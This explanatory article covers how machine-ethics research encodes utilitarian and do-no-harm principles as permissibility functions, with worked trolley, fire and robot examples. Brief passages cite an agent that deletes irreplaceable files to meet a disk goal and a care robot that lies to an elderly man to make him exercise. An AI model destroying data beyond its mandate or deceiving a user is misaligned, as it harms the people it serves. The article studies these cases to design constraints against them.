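# Encoding utilitarian and do-no-harm principles as rules for permissible action, and where their verdicts differ

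## What it means to write an ethical principle as a function

Machine ethics is the field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards people. Some researchers in the field use formal logic to write a principle from moral philosophy as an exact rule, which a program then applies to every action the machine could take next. Two common examples are the utilitarian principle, which permits an option if no available alternative has better results overall, and the do-no-harm principle, which permits an option if it causes no harm. The two conflict when, for example, the only way to save five people kills a sixth, because the utilitarian principle permits the rescue and the do-no-harm principle forbids it.

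To say exactly where the utilitarian and do-no-harm principles disagree, we have to write both in the same precise form. The usual form is a function, a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. A permissibility function takes a list of options with their consequences and returns the subset of options that the principle allows. Planners, robots and logic programs use such functions, whereas most AI systems now in use are language models, which learn their behavior through training.

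### The explicit ethical agent

The goal of this work comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sorts machines into four kinds in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical-impact agent has effects that matter morally, as a watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount because its engineers designed it to, without any internal representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, or acts as if it did, and fits them to the situation at hand. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents because full ones might never exist and implicit ones are not enough.

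He acknowledges that the difference between implicit and explicit is sometimes a matter of degree. A machine with a permissibility function is fairly clearly explicit, because the principle is a separate part of the program that a person can read, test or replace.

Instead of writing an ethical principle as a function, a designer could try to get good conduct by tuning the rewards and penalties that a goal-pursuing machine usually already has. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue against this with the example of an imaginary hospital robot that serves three patients and runs on a battery. The robot is in the room of a patient who needs resuscitation now. It has enough charge to resuscitate him but not to reach the charging station afterwards, and other emergencies are likely later. With suitable probabilities,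 the calculation favours leaving to recharge.

Baum and colleagues hold that the robot ought to stay. They add that even an ethicist who disagreed would probably not want anyone to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it leave would not trust it. So designers need to set explicit constraints beforehand that rule out some decisions.

This is weaker than it looks as an argument against utilitarianism, because loss of trust is itself a consequence, and a calculation that included it might well keep the robot in the room. Baum and colleagues grant roughly this for a machine that counted as a full moral agent. The demand for a guarantee in advance still stands. An explicit utilitarian rule can also provide a guarantee, though a different one from that provided by a list of forbidden acts.

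Writing a principle as a function also makes a system easier to check. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) notes that a program that satisfies a constraint gives mathematical certainty that a particular state will never come about. That certainty applies to the program's description of the world, and to the world itself only as far as the description is right. In her slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis says that most of these systems consist of a set of rules or values and a mechanism that uses them to make decisions. Stakeholders can, in theory, sign off the rules or values, which leaves engineers to check the mechanism.

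The drawback is that somebody has to choose the rules beforehand. Nallur doubts that such rules will work in situations the designer never anticipated, and the formal work doesn't show that they will.

### From a list of options to a verdict

An action is a single thing the agent can do, such as pulling a lever. A plan is a sequence of actions evaluated as a whole. Either can be an option, and so can doing nothing, where the situation allows it. Building the function starts with listing the options. The function can only select from this list, and for some principles, leaving out one option changes the verdict on the others.

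Next the program derives each option's consequence set, which contains the facts that hold once the agent has carried the option out. For this it needs a causal model, a set of statements about which facts follow from which actions and from which other facts. Some robots use simulation instead. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a paper on making machine intelligence dependable, describes a "consequence engine" by Winfield and colleagues that simulates the outcome of each candidate action and then filters the candidates.

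The designer then gives the facts moral weight. A value is a number, positive for something good and negative for something bad. In the simplest encodings, an option's value is the sum of the values of the facts in its consequence set. A harm is a fact that the designer counts as bad. The designer can treat every fact with negative value as a harm or mark harms directly. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) marks each statement directly as harmful or not harmful and leaves degrees of harm to future work.

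Numbers carry more information than labels but are easier to get wrong. Nallur describes a robot by Vanderelst and Winfield that encodes Asimov's three laws of robotics as penalties, with the largest for injuring a human or letting one come to harm. Nallur remarks that a small coding error could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

Last, the program applies the principle to the options and returns those that pass. The returned options are the permissible ones. Permissibility here is always relative to a principle, so the same option may be permissible under one principle and impermissible under another.

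The steps separate questions that ordinary moral argument tends to mix. What follows from an action is a question of fact, while which facts have value and how those values determine what is permissible are two questions of ethics. Two people who reject each other's verdicts can go through the steps to find where they disagree. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) make a similar division for moral theories in general. They show that two parameters are enough to represent any moral theory in a very large class: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how they matter. They call the permissibility function a rightness function, which maps each context to the set of actions permissible in it.

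### The trolley case in numbers

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever that turns it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) encodes this old philosophical example for HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots.

Their model has two action variables: a1 for pulling the lever and a2 for refraining. It has two consequence variables: c1 is true if the one person dies, and c2 is true if the five die. Two equations connect them:

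c1 := a1

c2 := ¬a1

The sign := means "takes its truth value from", and ¬ means "not". The one person dies if and only if the bystander pulls the lever, and the five die if and only if the bystander does not. The values follow the number of lives, so the death of the one counts −1 and their survival +1, while the deaths of the five count −5 and their survival +5.

| Option | The one person | The five people | Total value |
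|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever (a1) | dies, −1 | survive, +5 | 4 |
| Refrain (a2) | survives, +1 | die, −5 | −4 |

Counting survival as well as death doubles the gap between the options from 4 to 8 but does not change their ranking. The utilitarian principle therefore returns a set containing only pulling the lever.

The totals can't be used to apply a principle that forbids causing harm, because such a principle depends on which action caused which death. HERA tests for this by checking whether the action is a but-for cause of the death. An event is a but-for cause of an effect if both occur and the effect would not have occurred without the event. To check the second condition, the program intervenes on the model by forcing the event to be false, keeping every other equation, and recomputing the consequences. In the case where the bystander pulls the lever, forcing a1 to be false makes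 c1 false as well, so the pull caused the death of the one.

The variable a2, which represents refraining, appears in neither equation, so setting it to false changes nothing, and by this test refraining caused none of the five deaths. Lindner and colleagues intend this result. In their model, refraining never directly causes harm, though it may let harm happen. Many people would accept that, but a committed utilitarian would call it a prejudice. Either way, it is a moral position built into the variables and equations before any principle is applied. Moor expected that turning abstract ideas into programs could do much to refine them in this way.

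### Three published forms

The trolley model is an example of what Lindner and colleagues call a causal agency model, which is a list of six things, (A, C, F, I, u, W). A holds the action variables, C the consequence variables, and F the equations. The function u gives a whole number to each action and consequence. W is the set of options, each of which makes exactly one action true. I lists what the agent intends with each action; in the trolley case, whoever pulls the lever intends the five to survive. The utilitarian principle doesn't use I, but the principle of double effect does, because it allows harm as an unintended side effect but never as a means.

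The equations in F must not be circular, so that the program can determine every fact in order. It starts with the consequences that depend only on actions, then moves to those that depend on the first group, and so on. The principle is written as a logical formula. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a model, takes the model and the formula and determines whether each option in W is permissible. The options that pass form the permissible subset.

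HERA's designers admit two limits. The first is that somebody has to engineer the models, which Nallur also singles out as an important concern. The second is that the models contain facts but no persons, so a principle cannot distinguish between someone who only suffers from an action and someone who also receives something in return.

Limarga and colleagues judge whole plans. They write an ethical principle as

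EP: 2^Π × S → 2^Π

Here Π is the set of available plans, 2^Π is the set of all subsets of Π, and S is the set of possible starting situations. EP takes a set of plans and a starting situation, and returns a set of plans. The underlying causal model is the situation calculus, an established logic of action and change. Its axioms specify when each action is possible and which actions make each changeable fact true or false. The program uses these axioms to work out the state that a plan ends in. A function called goodness assigns that state a number, and a label called harmful marks the bad facts.

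The running example is a robot in a building where a fire has just started. The robot can evacuate the employees, extinguish the fire or call the fire department, in various orders. Employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them at once, and damage to the building grows until the fire is out. If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, the utilitarian version of EP returns five plans, all of which begin with the evacuation. If goodness also includes a reward for putting out the fire and a penalty for injuries, it returns four plans, two of which begin with extinguishing the fire.

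The starting situation was the same both times, but the goodness function changed. That function is not an argument in the notation EP: 2^Π × S → 2^Π. Values are part of the background there, so changing them in effect creates a new EP function.

Before EP runs, Π is already limited to executable plans that reach a goal Limarga and colleagues assume to be ethically permissible. Doing nothing therefore appears in Π only if it reaches the goal, whereas the HERA trolley model lists refraining as a separate option.

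The third form puts the values among the inputs. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, define an ethical reasoner as

ER: (L × EE × A) → P(A)

L is a logical language for describing the situation. EE is the type of the ethical encoding, which may be a table of values or a list of obligations and prohibitions. A is the set of actions, and P(A) is the set of all subsets of A, the same construction as 2^Π in other notation. The definition is loose, and on purpose, because it has to cover systems that differ widely. (Read strictly, it feeds in one formula and one action, where the accompanying text speaks of sets of both.)

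Keeping the encoding separate from the decision procedure is useful when circumstances change, because only the encoding has to change. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a smart home that switches off a light if the resulting state has a value above zero. Having the lights off is worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the light totals 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on. At night, the same action has the same physical effect but totals 1, so the light goes off.

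### Reading the returned set

All three forms lead to a set of options rather than a single best choice. This is partly because options can tie, as the five evacuation plans do, and partly because ethics is often only one of the things at stake. Once the principle has ruled out some options, the system can choose among the rest by speed, cost or battery charge. Baum and colleagues want a robot to work this way, pursuing its task as well as it can within the limits the principles set.

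A set also preserves distinctions that a single recommendation would lose. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building verifiable ethical properties into AI development, describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The returned subset determines this classification. Options outside it are forbidden, options inside it are permissible, and if it contains only one option, that option is obligatory. In the trolley case, the utilitarian principle returns only pulling the lever, so pulling it is obligatory.

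The set can also be empty. Limarga and colleagues stress this difference from planning software, which usually returns at least one plan that reaches the goal. In their fire example, the set is empty if injured employees and a damaged building both count as harms and the rule forbids ending with any harm that some available plan would have avoided. Evacuating first avoids the injuries, extinguishing first avoids the damage, and no plan can do both first. Every plan therefore ends with a harm that another plan would have avoided, so the rule permits none of them.

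An empty set means that every option violates the principle, a situation called a dilemma. It is not advice to do nothing. If doing nothing was on the list, it failed the test too. The utilitarian principle never produces a dilemma from a finite list of options, because at least one option is always no worse than the rest, even if all of them are terrible.

That difference depends on whether a principle evaluates each option by itself or compares it with the others. Limarga and colleagues formalise one rule of the first kind, which they call hedonism: a plan is permissible if it leaves things better than they were at the start, whatever other plans are available. (In the fire example, this rule also returns an empty set, because nobody has been injured at the start and no plan can improve on that.) The utilitarian principle compares plans, so its verdict on a plan can change when the alternatives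 change. Limarga and colleagues point out that the richest person in Timbuktu is not necessarily the richest person in the world, and in the same way the best plan on a short list may not be the best on a longer one. They criticise much earlier work in machine ethics for evaluating actions in isolation, which cannot capture a comparative principle.

Some harm rules compare plans with one another, as the one that emptied the set in the fire example does, but a rule against causing any death does not. To see the difference, suppose the bystander in the trolley case also has a brake that stops the trolley before it reaches anyone. Braking totals 1 + 5 = 6. Pulling the lever still totals 4, far better than refraining, but the utilitarian principle no longer permits it because braking totals more. A rule against causing any death forbids pulling the lever with or without the brake.

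## The utilitarian principle: permit only the best available outcome

The utilitarian rule permits an option only if no available option has a higher total value. Encoding it in a program also requires specifying what has value, when to measure it and which options to compare. Published versions differ on these points, which sometimes leads to different verdicts.

### Three encodings

In HERA, Lindner and colleagues define an option w as permissible if and only if, for every available option w′,

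u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(w′))

Here cons(w) contains the consequences that are true under option w and the negations of those that are false, and u adds up their values. Because the set includes negations, "the one person does not die" can have a value, and the points for survival in the trolley case come from such values. HERA also lets a designer assign a value to an action itself, but cons(w) contains no actions. If the designer assigns −1 to the act of lying instead of to the false belief it causes, the utilitarian total does not include that −1.

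*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the rule to sequences of actions. A plan is permissible if and only if its final state is at least as valuable as every other state the agent could reach. A state's value is the sum of the values of all the facts that hold in it. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses the same sum.

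Limarga and colleagues write the rule as

EP_util(Π, s0) = {π ∈ Π | goodness(π) ≥ goodness(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}

where s0 is the starting situation. Goodness can be any function that gives the end state a number, so it doesn't have to be a sum.

The encodings also differ in what they compare. HERA compares the options on a list. The 2019 rule compares a plan with every reachable state, including states in which the agent has not achieved its goal. EP_util compares only the plans in Π, all of which reach the goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver a parcel, which is worth 1, but every route to the door wakes a baby, which is worth −3. Delivery totals −2 and staying put totals 0. EP_util permits delivery, because Π contains no better plan. The 2019 rule forbids it, because staying put gives a better state. That leaves no permissible plan, since the 2019 paper counts a sequence as a plan only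 if it reaches the goal. EP_util avoids this result by assuming that the goal is ethically permissible, but this example puts that assumption in doubt.

### Why a plan has to be judged whole

Suppose a physiotherapy robot can free a patient's stiff shoulder with a stretch that hurts. Pain is worth −2, a freely moving shoulder is worth 5, and nothing else matters. Halfway through, the patient is in pain and the shoulder is still stiff, so the total is −2, compared with 0 for not starting. Applied to each action separately, the utilitarian principle would forbid the stretch. But by the end of the plan the pain is gone and the shoulder moves freely, so the total is 5 and the plan as a whole is permitted. Lindner and colleagues moved from evaluating actions to evaluating plans because an early loss may be necessary for a larger gain later.

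The total of 5 leaves out the pain because the pain is over by the end. If the robot could instead give a painless massage that frees the shoulder slightly less, for a total of 4, the principle would still permit only the painful stretch. To count the pain, the designer has to add a fact such as "the patient has been in pain", which becomes true during the stretch and stays true afterwards. If that fact is worth −2, the stretch's total drops to 3 and the principle permits only the massage. The 2019 paper leaves this choice to the designer. A single true-or-false fact also gives a second of pain the same weight as an hour, unless the designer adds more facts to record how long it lasted.

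### Credit for harm that does not happen

HERA's trolley model penalises death and rewards survival, so it counts each life twice. This doubling is sometimes harmless. Suppose a household robot bringing its owner a meal can either hurry and break a vase (−3) or go slowly and deliver the meal cold (−4).

| Credit for avoiding harm | Hurry | Go slowly | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −4 | Hurry |
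| Intact vase +3, hot meal +4 | −3 + 4 = 1 | −4 + 3 = −1 | Hurry |
| Intact vase +3 only | −3 | −4 + 3 = −1 | Go slowly |

The pattern arises because a credit changes a fact's effective weight. If a fact is worth b when true and k when false, giving the credit k has the same effect as adding k to every option's total and changing the fact's weight from b to b − k. The added k is the same for all options, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If every credit mirrors its penalty, so that k = −b, all the weights double and the ranking stays the same. If only some facts earn credit, those facts count for more than their penalties alone. In the last row, the vase has an effective weight of −3 − 3 = −6, which outweighs the meal's −4.

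Published models do not always assign a utility to both a consequence and its absence. In one of HERA's examples, a care robot lies to an elderly man to get him to exercise. The model assigns 5 to health, −5 to ill health and −1 to a false belief, but states no value for the absence of a false belief. Lying has a total utility of 4 and not lying has −5, so adding 1 for the absence of a false belief would not change the verdict, though it could in a closer case.

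Even uniform credit can change the verdict of a rule that compares a total with zero. The principle of double effect includes such a rule: the good must outweigh the bad. Pulling the lever totals −1 if only deaths count and 4 if survival counts too, so it meets this condition only with the credit.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, give credit to events instead of states. They separate a model of the Good, which says what has value, from a model of the Right, which says what is permissible. In one version of the Good, an event that involves people is bad in relation to each right it violates and good in relation to each right it doesn't. An event that affects five people counts five times as much as one that affects a single person. This credit varies between options because they can contain different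 numbers of events. If a rule added up these scores over a whole plan, the plan could score higher by including extra harmless events.

### Ties

All three encodings use ≥, so if several options tie for the highest total, all of them are permissible. With >, an option would have to beat every alternative, and a tie at the top would leave nothing permissible. Baum and colleagues get the same result as ≥ by ranking the options and permitting every option in the top class.

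How often plans tie depends on the scale used to measure goodness. Many plans tie if goodness is the number of uninjured people, but few do if it measures each injury to two decimal places. The rule then forbids a plan that falls short of the best by 0.01, just as it forbids one that falls short by 100.

Without a tie, the best option is obligatory, which leaves no room for acts that are good but go beyond duty. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how far a system should trust its moral rules, discusses a case in which option r is best by the utilitarian calculation. A new option, w, may cause more harm overall but is less severe for a passenger. The paper concludes that r is still the preferred utilitarian option but is no longer strictly required. None of the three encodings can give that verdict. If w has a lower total than r, r stays obligatory, so a system needs a different rule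 to permit both.

### Two neighbouring rules

The rule that Limarga and colleagues call hedonism compares each plan only with the starting state:

EP_hedon(Π, s0) = {π ∈ Π | goodness(π) > goodness(∅)}

where goodness(∅) is the value of the starting state. (In philosophy, hedonism more often means the view that only pleasure is good in itself.) They trace the rule to Berreby and colleagues. It permits a plan that does a little good even if another plan would do much more.

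However, the rule can forbid the best available rescue when a disaster is already on its way. The trolley case starts with six people alive, for a total of 6. Pulling the lever ends with a total of 4, so the rule forbids it. The rule even forbids braking, which saves everyone, because the total stays at 6 and the rule requires an increase.

HERA's Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it meets three conditions:

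- It has every good consequence that the other option has.
- It has no bad consequence that the other option lacks.
- It has at least one good consequence that the other option lacks, or lacks at least one bad consequence that the other option has.

In the trolley case, pulling the lever saves five people but kills one who would otherwise survive. Neither option dominates, so the Pareto principle permits both. In HERA's boat case, an overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. That person dies either way, so throwing him overboard saves the other three and adds no harm. It therefore dominates refraining, so the principle forbids refraining.

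The table compares the rules on these two cases and on a third, in which a robot with enough medicine for ten patients can treat all ten, treat one or do nothing. Each life in the boat case and each cure in the medicine case is worth one point.

| Case | Utilitarian | Better than the start | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, lever only | Pull | None | Pull, refrain |
| Boat | Throw | None | Throw |
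| Medicine | Treat ten | Treat ten, treat one | Treat ten |

The Pareto principle never forbids an option that the utilitarian principle permits. A dominating option has all the good consequences of the option it dominates, no extra bad ones and at least one difference in its favour, so its total is higher. An option with the highest total therefore cannot be dominated.

Applying the Pareto principle requires knowing only whether each consequence is good or bad, not how many broken vases equal a broken leg. But this also makes the principle very weak. If the sidetrack held a bicycle instead of a person, the principle would still permit letting the five die, because pulling the lever would wreck the bicycle. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles gave different verdicts in exactly the cases that people rated morally difficult. Two of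 the researchers who created HERA worked on that study, and its title describes the results as preliminary.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

A common objection to the utilitarian encodings is that they need relative weights for unlike goods, which the logic does not supply. Limarga and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, asking when it is acceptable to let someone get injured to prevent severe damage to a building, but they do not offer weights for the two harms.

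One reply is that the verdict depends only on how the outcomes rank, so many different numbers give the same one. Pulling the lever is permissible as long as five deaths count as worse than one. Exact values matter only when options are nearly equal, and people without a formula would probably disagree about those cases too.

Another reply is to rank the goods, which avoids the need for an exchange rate. Limarga and colleagues suggest applying safety first and using damage to the building only to choose among the remaining plans. In their fire example, this reduces five tied plans to two. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) also includes ordered classes of utility in its definition of an ethical decision problem. Under a strict ranking, however, the slightest difference in safety outweighs any amount of damage.

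Designers can also get the numbers from other people. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) has users supply the measures of utility that the robot tries to optimise. Other researchers infer values from people's choices. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss work based on the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Researchers used these responses to estimate how much value people implicitly place on, for example, saving a young person instead of an old one. Kim and colleagues object that what people prefer may not be what is valuable. If a culture assigned less value to a minority, cars programmed with those values would reproduce the bias.

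HERA can represent doubt about values by giving each possible assignment of values a probability. In one example, a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people. It doesn't know whether cakes are good (+1) or bad (−1), or whether the three deaths are good (+3) or bad (−3), so it starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. When the robot sees people praise a cake, its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking stays at 0.5, because the principle compares the options and killing might be even better. Its confidence rises to 0.8 only after it sees people condemn a death.

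### Grave harm to a few

A more serious objection is that, in a sum, benefits to enough people can outweigh terrible harm to one person. In the footbridge version of the trolley case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The 2019 planning paper gives this case the same totals as the lever case, 4 for acting and −4 for refraining, so the utilitarian principle permits the push. The model also assigns −1 to the act of pushing, but this doesn't change the total, which includes only facts in the final state. The paper notes that many people judge the two cases very differently.

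Making the penalty larger doesn't solve the problem. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must be scored at −10,001 to block the plan, but −2 is enough if there is only one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people stand to benefit. They are criticizing a program by Anderson and Anderson that learns how to weigh duties from ethicists' judgements, but their objection applies even more directly to a plain sum of gains and losses.

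A utilitarian can reply by evaluating general rules instead of single acts. A rule that let companies frame their employees would do great harm in the long run. *Accounting for Context* describes this view and adds that general rules may give undesirable results in unexpected situations.

Another possible reply is to change how the values combine. Kim and colleagues mention maximising the utility of the worst-off person, an idea based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. EP_util could use this measure without modification, because goodness need not be a sum. But the measure would not protect the man on the bridge. Somebody dies either way, so the worst-off person does equally badly under both options, and if the number of deaths breaks the tie, the principle permits only the push. Felix Lindner raised the same issue with lower stakes in a 2016 paper on whether a robot should intrude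 on one person's personal space to avoid intruding on several people's. He proposed four ways to combine the burdens on those affected.

### Utility as one condition among several

Hooker and Kim's own solution is to limit which options the sum compares. In the version they published with Thomas Donaldson, Kim and colleagues treat utility maximisation as one necessary condition for an ethical action, alongside two others. The action must be generalizable, which means that the agent can rationally believe its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same. Stealing a watch because you can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did it. The action must also respect autonomy, which means not interfering with other agents' ethical plans without their informed consent. The utility condition is then

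◇a ∀A′ ( E(C(a), A′(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), A′(a)) )

Agent a must be able to rationally believe that no ethical alternative to the proposed action has more utility. C(a) stands for the conditions that a takes as reasons, A for the proposed action, and A′ for any alternative. E means that the alternative is ethical, in the sense that it is available and passes the other two tests. The symbol ◇a means "a can rationally believe that", so a reasonable but mistaken belief about the outcome does not make an action wrong.

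Kim and colleagues base this condition on the idea that reasons are the same for everyone. If an agent believes that happiness has ultimate value, it must accept that this belief is equally valid for any other agent. It must therefore pursue happiness in a way that any agent could rationally choose, which utilitarians argue means maximising the total happiness of everyone affected.

This version rules out framing the manager no matter how many shareholders there are, so nobody needs to assign a value to her autonomy. An action with a modest total can also become permissible because one with a higher total has failed another test.

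The verdict then depends mostly on how interference is defined, which Hooker and Kim assume is clear enough for practical purposes. Kim and colleagues apply the autonomy test to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian but might be hit from behind. Braking passes because the driver can rationally believe that braking without a crash is possible, even if improbable. Failing to brake violates the pedestrian's autonomy, so the driver must brake, and there is no need to compare utilities. But if an omission can violate autonomy, then in the trolley case refraining from pulling the lever seems to violate the autonomy of the five, just as pulling it violates the autonomy of the one. The bystander would then have no permissible option.

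## The do-no-harm principle and its competing definitions

The do-no-harm principle permits an option if and only if it causes no harm. It doesn't sum benefits and harms across people, so sending an innocent manager to prison would be impermissible no matter how many shareholders benefited. A program can't apply the principle without a definition of causing harm, and most definitions compare the outcome with a baseline state.

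*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a patient who dies after nobody treats him. If a bystander with no duty of care decided not to help, the bystander failed to benefit the patient but did not harm him. If a doctor did nothing although clinical guidelines required treatment, the doctor's inaction counts as harmful. The inaction and the death are the same in both cases, but the verdicts differ because the baseline is no treatment for the bystander and standard treatment for the doctor.

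Researchers who encode the principle have chosen different baselines and often different names for it. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a survey of 60 papers, lists only one framework that applies a rule called "do no harm", from the planning paper by Lindner and colleagues. Rules with a similar aim predate that paper.

### The starting state as baseline

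*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two harm rules for planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent told to reduce disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files.

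Their stricter rule, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make the statement C false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the rule if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the world on the left, and θ replaces the variables in C with particular things. For the disk, C could be "f exists or f is on tape", and θ would pick out one file. With this C, the agent may delete a file only after backing it up. If a file was missing and had no backup at the start, C was already false of it, so the agent has no duty to recover it. The rule overrides the goal, so an agent that can free up space only by destroying valuable files has to refuse the order.

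The weaker rule, restore(C), is about tidiness:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Here Wₙ is the world at the end of the plan and G is the goal. The agent may decompress files while it works, as long as it compresses them again before it finishes. It may leave C false if the goal requires that. In the accompanying algorithm, the agent also gives up on any clean-up it can't achieve.

Both rules use the starting state as the baseline. This works well in the worlds Weld and Etzioni consider, because they assume the agent is the only cause of change. Doing nothing then leaves everything as it was, so the starting state and the result of inaction are the same. That assumption fails in the case of a runaway trolley, where everyone is alive at the start but five people die if the bystander does nothing. A designer then has to choose which of the two states to use as the baseline.

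### Deleting actions from the plan

Lindner and colleagues chose a version of inaction. Their planning model includes outside events, such as the trolley's movement, which happen at fixed times if their conditions hold. A plan π is permissible under their do-no-harm principle if and only if

for every fact f with u(f) < 0: if f holds at the end of π, then f holds at the end of every π′ in Del(π)

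Here Del(π) is the set of plans made by replacing some of the actions in π with an empty action, which does nothing. To apply the test, a program runs the plan and lists the harms at the end. It then reruns the plan with each set of actions removed in turn. If a harm disappears in any of these runs, the plan caused it and is impermissible. If removing an action makes a later one impossible, as when a robot can't carry a cup it never picked up, the program skips the later action too and continues.

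Removing a robot's actions one at a time would not be enough to tell whether it caused harm. Suppose it gives someone two doses of poison, either of which would kill. The victim still dies if only one dose is removed, so both must be removed to show that the robot caused the death.

Comparing a plan with doing nothing can also miss harm. Suppose a kitchen floor is wet, and a robot mops it dry and then spills water on it. The floor ends up wet, as it would have if the robot had done nothing. But if the spill is removed and the mopping kept, the floor ends up dry, so the deletion test forbids the plan. Lindner and colleagues designed the test to give this verdict. A dont-disturb rule for dry floors would allow the plan, because the floor was not dry at the start.

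Unlike dont-disturb, the test allows harm that the plan undoes before it ends. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project, built a planner around the test. The planner can't discard an unfinished plan that has caused avoidable harm, because a later action might repair the damage. Instead, it penalizes the plan so that the search tries others first. A designer who wants to forbid temporary harm can record it as a fact that stays true until the plan ends, as with the physiotherapy patient's pain.

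An empty plan always passes the deletion test because it contains no actions to remove. The test therefore never produces a dilemma when doing nothing is an option.

### Comparing a plan with the alternatives

Limarga and colleagues define three harm rules, all built from one condition. For a plan π and a harmful statement φ, the condition is

state(π) ⊬ φ, or state(π′) ⊢ φ for all π′ ∈ Π

The sign ⊢ means that φ follows from the state, and ⊬ means that it doesn't. So either the plan ends without the harm, or every plan in Π ends with it. A harm that no available plan could avoid never counts against a plan. The rules differ in which harms have to meet the condition:

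- No new harm applies it to every harm that is absent at the start.
- Remove harm applies it to every harm that is present at the start.
- Harm avoidance applies it to every harm.

It follows that harm avoidance permits exactly the plans that both of the other rules permit:

EP_aHarm = EP_nnHarm ∩ EP_rHarm

A plan passes harm avoidance exactly when it passes both no new harm and remove harm. If a plan passes both, it meets harm avoidance's condition for every harmful statement, because no new harm covers those absent at the start and remove harm covers those present. Conversely, a plan that passes harm avoidance meets the condition for both groups, so it passes both rules. Limarga and colleagues state only this second half, that harm avoidance is at least as strict as each of the others. The equivalence is derived here from their definitions.

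If injuries and damage to the building both count as harms in the fire example, a robot can satisfy either the "no new harm" rule or the "remove harm" rule, but not both. "No new harm" returns five plans that all begin with evacuation, because nobody is injured at the start. "Remove harm" returns five plans that begin with extinguishing the fire, which is already burning. No plan is on both lists, so "harm avoidance" returns the empty set.

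Lindner and colleagues define a rule, which they call Asimovian, that has the same form as harm avoidance. A plan is permissible if and only if, for every harm at the end of it, no alternative plan ends without that harm. They prove that every Asimovian-permissible plan also passes the deletion test. If such a plan ends without harm, the deletion test has nothing to check. If it ends with some harm, every alternative also ends with that harm. The alternatives include the shortened versions of the plan, so the plan passes the deletion test.

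This proof works only if the shortened versions count as alternatives even when they miss the goal. In the earlier example, the robot can't deliver its parcel without waking a baby. If only plans that deliver the parcel counted, waking the baby would be unavoidable and the Asimovian rule would permit the delivery. The deletion test would still forbid it, because the baby sleeps on if the robot stays put. Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a sequence that reaches the goal, but here they clearly mean to include sequences that miss it, because they hold that the Asimovian rule forbids pulling the lever in the trolley case. The goal there is to save the five, and the only way to avoid killing the one is to refrain, which misses that goal. Limarga and colleagues, in contrast, put only goal-reaching plans into Π, so their harm avoidance would permit the delivery.

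Neither the deletion test nor no new harm implies the other. Mopping the floor and then wetting it again satisfies no new harm, because the floor was already wet, but fails the deletion test. Refraining in the trolley case passes the deletion test but violates no new harm.

### Harm as a means

The principle of double effect includes a ban on harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues also encode this ban as a separate rule, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle. To test whether a fact is a means to a goal, the program keeps the plan's actions but deletes that fact from the effects of some of those actions. If the plan then no longer achieves the goal, the fact was a means to it. Under this principle, a plan is permissible if and only if no harm present at its end was a means to a goal.

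In the lever case, the five survive even if the death of the one is deleted from the model, so his death is a side effect and the principle permits pulling the lever. In the footbridge case, the big man's body on the track stops the trolley. Without that effect the five die, so the principle forbids pushing him.

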